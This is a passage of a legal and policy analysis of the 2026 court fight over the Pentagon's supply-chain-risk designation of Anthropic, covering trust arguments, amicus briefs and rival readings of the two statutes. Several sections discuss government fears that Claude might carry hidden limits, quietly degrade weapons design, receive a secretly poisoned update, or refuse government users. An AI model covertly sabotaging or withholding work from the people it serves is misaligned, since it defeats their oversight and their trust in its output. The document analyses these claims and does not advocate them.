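The remaining claim also gets some support from Hegseth's January strategy. A Department that wants each new model within 30 days of its release would have to accept an unfamiliar version from Anthropic again and again, with little time to study it. (Anthropic answers that the Department tests every version and decides whether to install it.)

The government's fear of a poisoned update is harder to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum. The government told the California court that it feared secret changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". As Judge Lin pointed out, Anthropic could not have removed that danger by signing the Department's terms on February 27, yet Hegseth had offered it that way out. The government might reply that signing would have restored some trust by showing that Anthropic accepted the Department's authority. That answer is coherent, and it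 means that the company's attitude was a large part of what the Department was judging.

The Department's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months raised a similar problem. Gizmodo reported that a CNBC interviewer asked Michael why the Pentagon would not remove a genuine supply chain risk immediately, especially when it was still using Claude in the war with Iran. Michael replied that the designation was not punitive and that removal takes time. Removing software built into many systems surely does take time, but the Department was still willing to tolerate for months a risk that Michael had called unacceptable.

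### Why the government says trust is enough

By the summer, the government's case depended on its theory of trust, which starts from Anthropic's own public account of how it trains Claude. The company trains Claude to follow written principles, which it calls a constitution, so that the model will weigh helpfulness against harm and respect values like privacy and political freedom. It also trains Claude to refuse certain tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. The D.C. Circuit's majority quoted Amodei's statement that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

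To the government, this showed that Anthropic could put its moral views into its product and regularly did so. The company also believed that two lawful military uses were wrong or unsafe, and was willing to risk its agreement with the Department over that belief. The Department could not inspect Claude to check whether those beliefs had influenced the version it was using. It had also seen Claude refuse requests from government users, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

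Michael explained the worry on the *All-In* podcast a few days after the designation. He said that if Claude has a "policy bias" that comes from Anthropic's constitution, culture and people, he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons for him, Semafor reported. He had no problem with Boeing using it to build commercial jets. A refusal is easy to notice, but a slightly worse missile design might not be. Michael's Boeing example also shows how far the Department had already moved from the Hegseth Directive, which as written barred Boeing from any business with Anthropic.

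Sharon Swingle, the Justice Department lawyer who argued the case in the D.C. Circuit on May 19, made much the same point, saying Claude might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Two of the three judges seemed receptive. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

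Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms and then secretly subverted its systems, rather than argue in public for months over two contract clauses. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was plotting against the military, but it is less effective against a milder version of the government's fear that involves no plot. A company with sincere beliefs about weapons could, perhaps unknowingly, train a model that hesitates when a soldier needs it to act. Whether statutes written about sabotage cover that risk is a separate question.

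A more basic problem with the theory is that every developer of a large language model chooses how the model should behave and could hide something in an update. Because the government had conceded that Claude was technically no worse than its rivals, only Anthropic's conduct could distinguish the company from other developers. In Judge Lin's view, that conduct amounted to asking questions and publicly explaining why it would not sign.

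The government tried to show that it had distrusted Anthropic before their dispute became public. It cited an email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust. Judge Lin read the email as a request that Anthropic trust the Department. She found no discussion of Anthropic's trustworthiness in the record until after newspapers had reported the dispute.

### The legal defense in outline

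The government first argued that the First Amendment did not apply because it had acted in response to something Anthropic did. Its lawyers wrote in March that Anthropic's refusal to lift the restrictions "is conduct, not protected speech", RTÉ reported. The order of events gives this argument some force. The Department gave Anthropic a security clearance and a large agreement during the years when Amodei was warning about the dangers of AI. It moved against the company only when Anthropic turned down a contract term.

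The lawyers added that the Department would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. They also argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating afterward. The judges who denied Anthropic a stay in April called the company's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September the majority agreed with the government that the contract term was the reason. A month earlier, Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the actions before her.

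The Justice Department made the related argument that Anthropic had lost nothing it was entitled to keep. It wrote in its March 19 filing in the D.C. Circuit that the company "has no right to contract with the Department" (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says*, 2026). Anthropic had already conceded that it had no right to Pentagon contracts. It was suing over the label and its exclusion from other companies' contracts, so the argument addresses only a small part of its case.

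The government also argued that courts should review its predictions of supply chain risk very lightly, because such predictions fall within the Department's special expertise. Judges cannot easily tell how much risk a military network can tolerate, and they may never learn what harm a wrong guess has caused. The D.C. Circuit took this argument seriously from the beginning. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that when the court denied the stay during an active military conflict, it was reluctant to take on the "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Department obtains vital AI technology. Judge Lin also accepted that national security judgments deserve deference, but she found nothing concrete in the record to defer to.

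Finally, the government contended that distrust of a supplier is a lawful reason to exclude it. Both statutes cover the risk that someone "may" commit sabotage, so the Department does not have to catch someone first. When a buyer cannot inspect a product, the seller's character is some of the best evidence available. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical vendor "reserves control" over lawful uses.

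This argument seems right but incomplete. Banks and intelligence services refuse to deal with people they don't trust, usually without proof of wrongdoing. But a private firm that distrusts a supplier just goes to another one. Under the two statutes, the Department can also make its contractors drop the supplier from covered work, which is why Congress required more than unease. Judge Lin feared that if distrust alone were enough, the Department could treat any stubborn vendor as an adversary of the United States.

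### What OpenAI accepted

On the night of February 27, hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Department. OpenAI said the Department may use its models for all lawful purposes, and that the contract also reflected the company's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and its view that humans must be responsible for the use of force. But the contract's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Department policy already requires human control. OpenAI kept the right to run its own technical safeguards. A few days later, it announced an added term against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

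OpenAI's agreement supports Hegseth's claim that other leading vendors would accept the Department's central demand. Other vendors accepted it too. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025, and Hegseth added xAI's Grok a month later while complaining about "woke AI", according to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. By May 1 the Department had signed contracts with seven vendors.

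OpenAI's terms on weapons also fit the government's principle about who decides, because they leave the final decision to the government. Both companies said they opposed the same uses, but Anthropic wanted a ban that would remain in force if the Department changed its policy, while OpenAI accepted one that depends on that policy.

Critics objected to this feature. In the internal memo that leaked on March 4, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he later apologized for the memo's tone. He argued that Hegseth could unilaterally change the policy on human control of weapons, according to Robo Rhythms' *Amodei's Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, a blog post that takes his side. Amodei also wrote that the Department had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", a request he found "very suspicious" because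 that use worried the company most. OpenAI's later term on surveillance partly addresses this concern, but the word "intentionally" makes it debatable whether the term covers data on Americans that a search collects by accident.

The agreement with OpenAI is less helpful to the government's argument about trust. OpenAI's models are as opaque as Claude, and the company publicly said it would keep its own technical safeguards around them. If the Department could not tolerate a vendor's values in a model it could not see inside, it should have worried about OpenAI too. It evidently believed that a company that had accepted its terms would not secretly work against them, which is a judgment about the company and has little to do with the software.

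OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, disagreed with the government's designation. According to The Decoder, LaRossa, speaking for OpenAI at a conference, said that the company was working to have the designation removed and that such a label "shouldn't be applied to a U.S. industry counterpart".

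## Who supported each side in court

OpenAI publicly opposed the designation but did not file a brief in the D.C. Circuit. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed one together as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), people who are not parties to a case but offer the judges arguments or information. The employees had already asked to be heard in California on March 9, the day Anthropic sued.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 amicus briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Many of the same groups also filed briefs with Judge Lin, who accepted the first five and invited more from both sides (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit accepted eight briefs on April 8, in the same order that denied Anthropic a stay, and later rejected two, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

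The fifteen-to-one count mainly reflects who was willing to speak up, because amici choose whether to file. The briefs were also not all independent, since one law firm, Crowell & Moring, wrote for both Microsoft and the main technology trade associations.

### Technology companies

Four of those associations filed jointly as the Industry Trade Associations (2026): TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). They addressed what happens to everyone else who sells technology to the government, and took no position on whether Claude should guide weapons.

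The associations wrote that the government has relied for decades on ordinary commercial software, which usually comes with the seller's own terms. A buyer who dislikes those terms can negotiate or go elsewhere. The Department, they argued, had instead turned a disagreement over terms into a national security finding without following the steps Congress laid down. If an agency may do that, they said, the procurement rules protect no one, and technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk, leaving the Department with fewer suppliers. They also warned that treating an American company like a foreign adversary would help China sell AI abroad.

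The associations' other main argument was that the government had confused their members, many of whom use Claude in products they sell to the government or to help make those products. A company whose engineers had written some of their code with Claude could not tell whether it had to rebuild the product. The associations complained that their members had spent weeks "parsing the meaning of social media posts" and shifting official statements. This is a fair complaint about the Hegseth Directive, which the government's lawyers later declined to defend as written. It is weaker against the formal designations, because a lawyer can look up the statutes and contract clauses that determine their reach.

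The associations acknowledged their own interests in the case. Rebuilding products costs their members money. They also told the court that they often take part in First Amendment cases about age checks, social media bans and control over what an algorithm shows people. Here they argued that the Department was forcing Anthropic to alter Claude, which they called its "expressive product". A ruling that an AI model is a form of expression could help technology companies resist many kinds of regulation, perhaps including AI safety rules that Anthropic supports. Judge Lin did not need to decide that question, because she relied on statements by Anthropic and Amodei rather than on Claude's output.

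Another trade group, the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), backed Anthropic in both courts, including with its *Amicus Brief of ACT in Support of Summary Judgment* (2026). ACT, also known as the App Association, represents smaller software developers.

Microsoft was the only large company to file in its own name during the first week. Microsoft's *Proposed Amicus Brief* (2026), dated March 10, supported Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can issue before ruling on an injunction. Microsoft did not file in the D.C. Circuit. It had competing interests in the dispute. In November 2025 it had announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, but it is also a major supplier to the Department and owns a large share of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

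Neither Google nor Amazon Web Services filed its own brief in the D.C. Circuit, though both had a stake in the case. They sell cloud computing to the Department, and Anthropic's disclosure statement, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, names them as affiliates.

### People who build AI

The employees of OpenAI and Google wrote in their personal capacities. Their employers compete with Anthropic and had agreed to supply the Department on terms that Anthropic refused.

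When both sides sought summary judgment in California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about AI. They argued that the people who build these models best understand how they fail and how someone might misuse them catastrophically, but that those people depend on companies that want government contracts. If one company's public warnings can cost it billions of dollars, they said, employees elsewhere have a reason to withhold their own, and the government and the public lose the advice they most need.

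The legal test is whether the government's conduct would deter an ordinary person from speaking, so it did not matter that the thirty-eight people who signed a brief against the government were plainly not too frightened to speak. The Department did not dispute that the conduct would deter an ordinary person, which means the brief supported a point Anthropic had already won. It did not help with the harder question of why the government acted.

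### Former officials and judges

People who had worked in national security filed three briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Former secretaries of the military services and retired senior officers filed one, and former senior national security officials filed another. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and then the Pentagon under President Barack Obama, filed the third jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on April 22, two weeks after the court refused a stay.

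The government claims that supply chain risk is a matter for military experts, but some of the signers who supported Anthropic had once been those experts. Their support makes it harder to present the case as civilian judges second-guessing soldiers. However, former officials no longer answer for the consequences of a bad decision, and they don't have the Department's current intelligence. A court that believes in deferring to the Secretary of War defers to the office, so it would not have the same reason to defer to Panetta, who left that office in 2013.

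The largest group was 149 former judges, who filed in both courts with the Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group that has opposed the Trump administration in many other lawsuits. Their brief is therefore less neutral than the number of signers might suggest. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, filed alone in both courts. His California brief was among the first five that Judge Lin accepted.

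The American Federation of Government Employees, a federal workers' union, also wrote to Judge Lin. It had an unusually direct interest in her ruling because the Ninth Circuit had ruled against it in its own challenge to a Trump executive order. The union had called that order retaliation, and the government had defended it on national security grounds. Judge Lin had to distinguish the Ninth Circuit's decision from Anthropic's case, and she noted that the executive order itself contained no retaliatory language, while the measures against Anthropic did.

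### Civil liberties groups

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) wrote a brief about surveillance, where Anthropic's own evidence was thin. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they described the brief's purpose as "contextualizing the speech at issue", by which they meant showing the judges that the surveillance problem Anthropic was talking about was real.

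They described the data that agencies can buy, and what AI can do with it, much as Amodei did, but they said more about the law.

They argued that intelligence agencies read the Constitution narrowly, and cited a 2021 memo in which the Department's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for data it buys. They also argued that existing protections are hard to enforce. The ACLU had encountered this difficulty when it represented the people whose challenge to a surveillance law the Supreme Court threw out in 2013.

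The First Amendment gives special protection to speech on matters of public concern, and the government argued that Anthropic had merely aired a contract dispute. But if the law leaves Americans this exposed, a company's refusal to help looks much more like a contribution to public debate. Judge Lin reached the same conclusion, though she did not cite this brief.

The argument is awkward for Anthropic because it also supports Michael's complaint that the company's terms went beyond the law. The ACLU and CDT would answer that the speech mattered precisely because the terms went further than the law.

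The ACLU's brief goes further than Anthropic's own position on surveillance. It counts the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone calls and text messages abroad among the government's sweeping surveillance programs, while Anthropic's limit covered only Americans. Even if Anthropic had won every point in its contract talks, the ACLU would probably still have objected to some of what Claude was doing.

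The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free speech group known as FIRE, led a second coalition, which first wrote to Judge Lin on the day Anthropic sued. Its partners were the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which works on digital rights; the libertarian Cato Institute; Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group; and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow at Cato, speaking for herself in Metz and Jenkins's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, said the government had gone far beyond the least restrictive way to protect itself, "even if there are security concerns" about using Claude. Cato generally opposes the kind of AI regulation that Anthropic favors, so its support seems to come more from worry about government power than from agreement about AI.

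### Support from the right, investors and churches

Several of Anthropic's other supporters are not obvious opponents of the President. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, organized the first amicus brief in the D.C. Circuit. Its co-signers included the Institute for Progress, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), part of a free-market group that campaigns against government waste, filed in the D.C. Circuit in April. It wrote to Judge Lin in June, and Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) called the government's conduct a "government-wide boycott".

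The Freedom Economy Business Association, a conservative business group, filed jointly with left-leaning investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Investor Advocates for Social Justice. The American Federation of Teachers joined them in April. These groups would disagree about which values a company should hold, but they share an interest in companies being allowed to hold values and still do business with the government.

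A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists also backed Anthropic in both courts, and the Faith Family Technology Network backed it in the D.C. Circuit. The Catholic Church has been stricter than Anthropic about weapons. In 2024, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, while Amodei presented his limit on such weapons as temporary.

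Among the amicus briefs that did not back the government, the sharpest criticism of Anthropic came from human rights groups that supported neither side. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) announced their brief, filed in California on March 13, which focused on the civilians whom AI-assisted targeting might kill. Michael De Dora of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that neither Anthropic nor the Department "gets to define for themselves" what is safe or lawful in such targeting, because the laws of war bind both. On this view, Anthropic's two limits could give a false sense of security, since they allow Claude to help choose targets as long as a person approves the attack. Some of these organizations filed another brief in June, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Human Rights and Tech Organizations Amicus Brief Anthropic v. DOW* (2026).

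### The brief for the government

Joel Thayer, a lawyer and senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Former officials from Trump's first term founded AFPI in 2021, and it remains close to the administration.

Thayer first argues, as Hegseth had, that officials who answer to the voters should decide how the military fights. He then argues that once the military has built a model into its systems, a vendor that can withhold it, alter it or attach conditions to its use has power over something commanders rely on. According to Thayer's summary of the brief, that power can create an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

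This argument is in some ways better than the one in the Michael memo, because it doesn't depend on believing that Anthropic would betray the country. If software fails during an operation, it matters little to the commander whether the supplier acted out of malice or conscience. The argument also explains why the Department might see a contract clause as a security problem.

Thayer's argument is too broad. Any supplier can end a contract or decline to deliver the next version of its product. If that is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, the label fits most of the firms that sell software to the Pentagon. Thayer would presumably limit it to critical vendors that reserve control over lawful military uses, but a buyer worried about such a vendor can stop buying from it. The argument also works only if the statute covers risks that don't involve sabotage, and the two statutes are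 worded differently on this point.

After Judge Lin's ruling, Thayer agreed with her that the government cannot end a court's review by invoking "national security". He also conceded that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". But he objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The trade associations regard negotiated limits on a product as normal commerce, while Thayer sees them differently when the customer is an army.

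### What the judges did with the briefs

Judge Lin cited two amicus briefs in her August order, both to show how the government's actions affected people other than Anthropic. She used one, by the 38 AI employees, as evidence that the actions discouraged professional debate.

The other was the brief that the Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed in California in June. She quoted its account of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and its members' fear that the government might do the same to them. She also cited it when describing defense contractors reconsidering their use of Claude. The quoted passage names no company and gives no figures, and the associations had used the same words in the D.C. Circuit in April. By June, her injunction had been blocking the measures in the California case for more than two months.

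The two briefs still had some practical effect, because Judge Lin later referred to this part of her order when she explained why a permanent injunction was necessary. She wrote that the chilling effects would keep growing without one. She relied on the parties' evidence and earlier cases for her findings about the government's motives and the limits of Section 3252.

The D.C. Circuit majority mentioned none of the 16 briefs in its opening summary of its reasons, but its reasoning there is close to Thayer's. It stressed the Pentagon's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed, a concern that does not depend on a plot by Anthropic. The Justice Department had made much the same argument, so the resemblance does not show that Thayer persuaded the majority.

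The trade associations had asked the court to keep contract disputes separate from security findings, and they lost. CCIA responded within hours with Jones's (2026) *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*. A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticized the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

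## Did the statutes authorize the designation and the bans?

CCIA objected to how the D.C. Circuit read a definition of "supply chain risk." Congress has defined the term twice, in laws passed about eight years apart, and changed some of the words the second time. The Department used both laws against Anthropic on the same day and for largely the same reasons. Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the older definition, and the D.C. Circuit held that it fit the newer one.

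Some of what Trump and Hegseth ordered on February 27 did not fall under either law. The government had to find other authority for those orders or stop defending them.

### Two definitions of the same phrase

Under Section 3252, the risk must be that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it, at any stage from design to maintenance. The adversary must do this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the way the system works.

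Section 4713 repeats much of that wording but replaces "an adversary" with "any person". It adds extracting data to the list of harmful acts and ends that list with "otherwise manipulate", where the older law has "otherwise subvert". It also replaces "degrade" with "manipulate". The newer law protects information technology more generally, and the data on it.

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | The facts about Anthropic |
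|---|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "An adversary" | "Any person" | An American company with a Top Secret facility clearance that refused a contract term |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it | Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Lin found no basis for expecting a secret change |
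| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use for the agency's work | The Department used Claude for classified and unclassified work |
| With what result | They spy on the system, or deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its operation | They spy on the product, or deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its operation | Claude has refused some requests from government users |
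| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same | Hegseth made both findings. The Department could have stopped buying Claude itself, but its contractors might still have used it |

In a federal statute, "person" normally includes a company, so Anthropic was plainly "any person". But it was debatable whether Anthropic was an "adversary", and whether a developer subverts or manipulates a model by training it to refuse some requests.

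Anthropic intentionally trains Claude to refuse some requests, and says so publicly. The judges disagreed about whether acting intentionally is enough to show bad intent, or whether the law also requires malice or deceit.

### Where the two laws came from

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service broke into the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. In a 2010 report quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, senators warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon open to attack, and they worried that suppliers might slip "counterfeit or malicious code" into important systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

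The law's procedures suggest that Congress expected it to be used on spies rather than ordinary suppliers. The government normally has to give a contractor notice and a chance to answer before suspending it or barring it from federal work, but Section 3252 requires neither. Judge Lin thought the likely reason was that Congress expected the targets to be foreign actors, who mostly lack due process rights. She noted that Congress relied on internal checks instead. The Secretary must consult his procurement officials, put his findings in writing and explain them to committees of Congress.

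Section 3252 began as a temporary power, and Congress made it permanent in August 2018. That December, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which contains Section 4713. By then Congress had barred federal agencies from using products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, each time by name. The new law let agencies act against a risky supplier without waiting for Congress to name it.

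The second law also arose from fear of foreign governments, and Anthropic relied on this. In its March request for a stay, quoted by CCIA, Anthropic argued that Congress meant to guard against hostile nations and "other bad actors", and that an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries was neither. But neither definition contains the word "foreign".

The judges had little earlier practice to guide them. Judge Lin noted in March that the government had never applied this kind of designation to a domestic company (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called the 2018 law "rarely used", and Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, called it "relatively untested". Rare use does not make a power unlawful, but it meant that nobody could point to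 a settled practice of using either law against a supplier over its contract terms.

### Judge Lin on Section 3252

Michael wrote that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" amounted to an operational veto, which "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". Judge Lin rejected that conclusion because the definition does not mention contract terms. She read its verbs as "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

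In court, the government's lawyers relied instead on the fear of a poisoned update, which fits the statute better because it at least involves sabotage. Judge Lin still found no reason to expect that Anthropic would move from open disagreement to secret tampering. She called this an "inferential leap" that the government had not explained, and thought sabotage would be a surprising end to months of cordial negotiations. (Whether Anthropic had the technical means is a separate question.)

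She also rejected the idea that distrust could make Anthropic an adversary. An information technology vendor, she wrote, does not become a "potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract. She did not say that an American company could never be one. But if the Secretary could use the label on any supplier he found "too arrogant or difficult", she reasoned, the limits Congress put on his power would mean nothing, and the Department could always bypass the normal rules that protect contractors from arbitrary exclusion.

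Section 3252 also requires that an exclusion be "necessary". Judge Lin pointed out that the Department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems, with Anthropic's help. The government answered that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That concern is fair, because the Department got most of its access to Claude through other companies, and canceling its direct agreement with Anthropic would not necessarily have removed Claude from their products.

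Judge Lin gave two replies. The better one is that Michael never mentioned subcontractors as a reason for the designation, and a court reviews the reasons an agency had when it acted. She also wrote that ordinary procurement rules seem able to handle risky subcontractors, and cited one that bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has suspended or debarred. But the government had not debarred Anthropic, and the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include the ordinary version of Claude. Although the example therefore doesn't show that the Department had an easy alternative, it does show that the Department should have explained why the alternatives would not work, which Judge Lin found it had failed to do.

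In her view, even "maximum deference" to the Department's predictions could not justify one with no articulable basis. She required only that the Department have some reason, beyond their disagreement, to think that Anthropic might commit sabotage.

Section 3252 also limits court review when the government restricts the disclosure of its determination. Lawfare argued that the limit might protect only the decision to keep information secret, and that even if it covered more, Anthropic had several other ways to get into court. The limit did not hinder Anthropic in the end, because the government had filed the entire administrative record on the public docket, as Judge Lin noted in her discussion of due process.

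### The D.C. Circuit majority on Section 4713

Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, started from the newer definition and reached the opposite result. His argument depends on the meaning of two verbs.

According to CCIA's account of the opinion, he took the first word, "manipulate", to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which a person can do honestly. He took the second, "deny", to mean "to decline to grant or allow". With these meanings, the definition covers the risk that any person may skillfully control a product so that it declines to do something, as Anthropic does every time it trains a version of Claude to refuse a task.

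The majority found that this was more than a theoretical possibility. Katsas wrote for the court that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these have stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. He also relied on the dispute over the military operation overseas.

The majority accepted that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes both passages. Under the majority's reading, a developer that disables a weapon because it hates the United States creates the same kind of risk as one that does so because it fears for civilians.

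Anthropic answered that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Department has to keep taking new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic's control over new versions matters for the definition because a supplier can manipulate a product's design before delivery, without access to it later.

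The majority was also more lenient than Judge Lin about alternatives. The Secretary could have tried to find out which contractors used Claude, for what, and whether each use was safe, but the majority accepted that he could avoid the risk by "making a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of that inquiry. But a complete exclusion is always quicker than a partial one. If speed and convenience are enough, it is hard to see when the requirement to consider "less intrusive measures" would ever prevent a Secretary from excluding a supplier.

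Katsas stressed that courts owe the Department "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security". That deference can support the finding that Claude was risky enough to exclude, but it cannot support the majority's interpretation of "manipulate", which has to be justified by the statute's text. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide what statutes mean without deferring to an agency's reading.

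The D.C. Circuit, as Bot Mutiny reports, had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, the older law. It held only that those conclusions did not control a case under Section 4713. The two judgments are therefore compatible on the statutes, because the same company can be a supply chain risk under one federal law and not under another that uses the same phrase.

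### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the oral argument in May, Judge Henderson called the Department's action "spectacular overreach". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she also said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness."

In her dissent, Henderson argued that Section 4713 does not cover what Anthropic did. The section's phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and words in a list usually take some of their meaning from the words around them. Henderson concluded that the phrase refers to acts of the same sort, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the law's legislative history, which she read as showing concern about "nefarious actors".

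The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly states that Henderson argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. That position would have given her little reason to dissent, and it contradicts the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her dissent. It also contradicts Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), in which the law professor Eugene Volokh explains that Henderson never reached the First Amendment question because she had concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion. The summary probably omitted the word "not" by mistake.

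Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's "sterilized definition". Under it, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions on its product poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating that product. Any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

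The majority's definition is wide enough to cover ordinary software. A program that stops running when its license expires fits it, because the maker has skillfully controlled the product to make it stop. So does a drone programmed not to fly near airports. OpenAI's models fit too, since OpenAI told the Department that it would keep its own technical safeguards. The majority could reply that the Secretary must also find an exclusion necessary for national security, and that no Secretary will bother to exclude a word processor. That is probably true of word processors, but because the definition covers almost every supplier, a supplier's real protection is the Secretary's restraint.

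### Is a dictionary enough?

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He thinks the legislative history (the hearings, committee reports and floor speeches before the vote) describes a different kind of threat. He concedes that legislative history cannot decide a case by itself, but points out that Supreme Court justices with different views about how to read statutes have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

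The best reply is that a law's text determines what it covers, and that is often more than the problem Congress had in mind. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work covers men who harass other men, although this was surely not what concerned Congress when it passed the law. Similarly, Congress may have been thinking about Russia and China in 2018 and still have written a law that applies to a company in San Francisco.

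Congress's choice of words also arguably supports the majority. Congress had made the older definition permanent only four months before and could have used it as a model. In the new definition, it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Courts usually assume that such changes in wording signal a change in meaning. The new definition also applies "maliciously" only to adding an unwanted function. If Congress had wanted to require malice in every case, it could have put the word at the front of the list.

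These are good arguments, but they do not all prove the same thing. "Any person" widens the group of people who might pose a risk without specifying how they must behave. Henderson can accept it completely, because anybody can commit sabotage, including an American company. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" is her main difficulty, because "manipulate", unlike "subvert", does not always imply something underhand. "Extract data" is a smaller problem for her. A company can collect a customer's data openly, but in a law about spying the phrase more naturally suggests theft.

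"Manipulate" has more than one ordinary meaning, so a dictionary cannot settle which one applies here. It can mean operating something, as a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls, or deceiving someone, as a con man manipulates his victim. The choice depends on the rest of the sentence, where "sabotage" and "maliciously" seem to favor the second sense. The majority's sense also makes the earlier items in the list nearly redundant, since anyone who sabotages a product or adds an unwanted function to it has already "arranged" or "controlled" it in some way.

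Henderson's reading therefore seems somewhat better, because it explains why the list contains the words it does, while the majority's explains only the last of them. But her reading also has a drawback. If a supplier openly built a model that refused to fire on a certain country's ships, and the Department's contractors kept putting it into weapons, Section 4713 would not apply because nobody had deceived anyone. The Department would have to write better contracts, as governments do with most products that don't do what they want.

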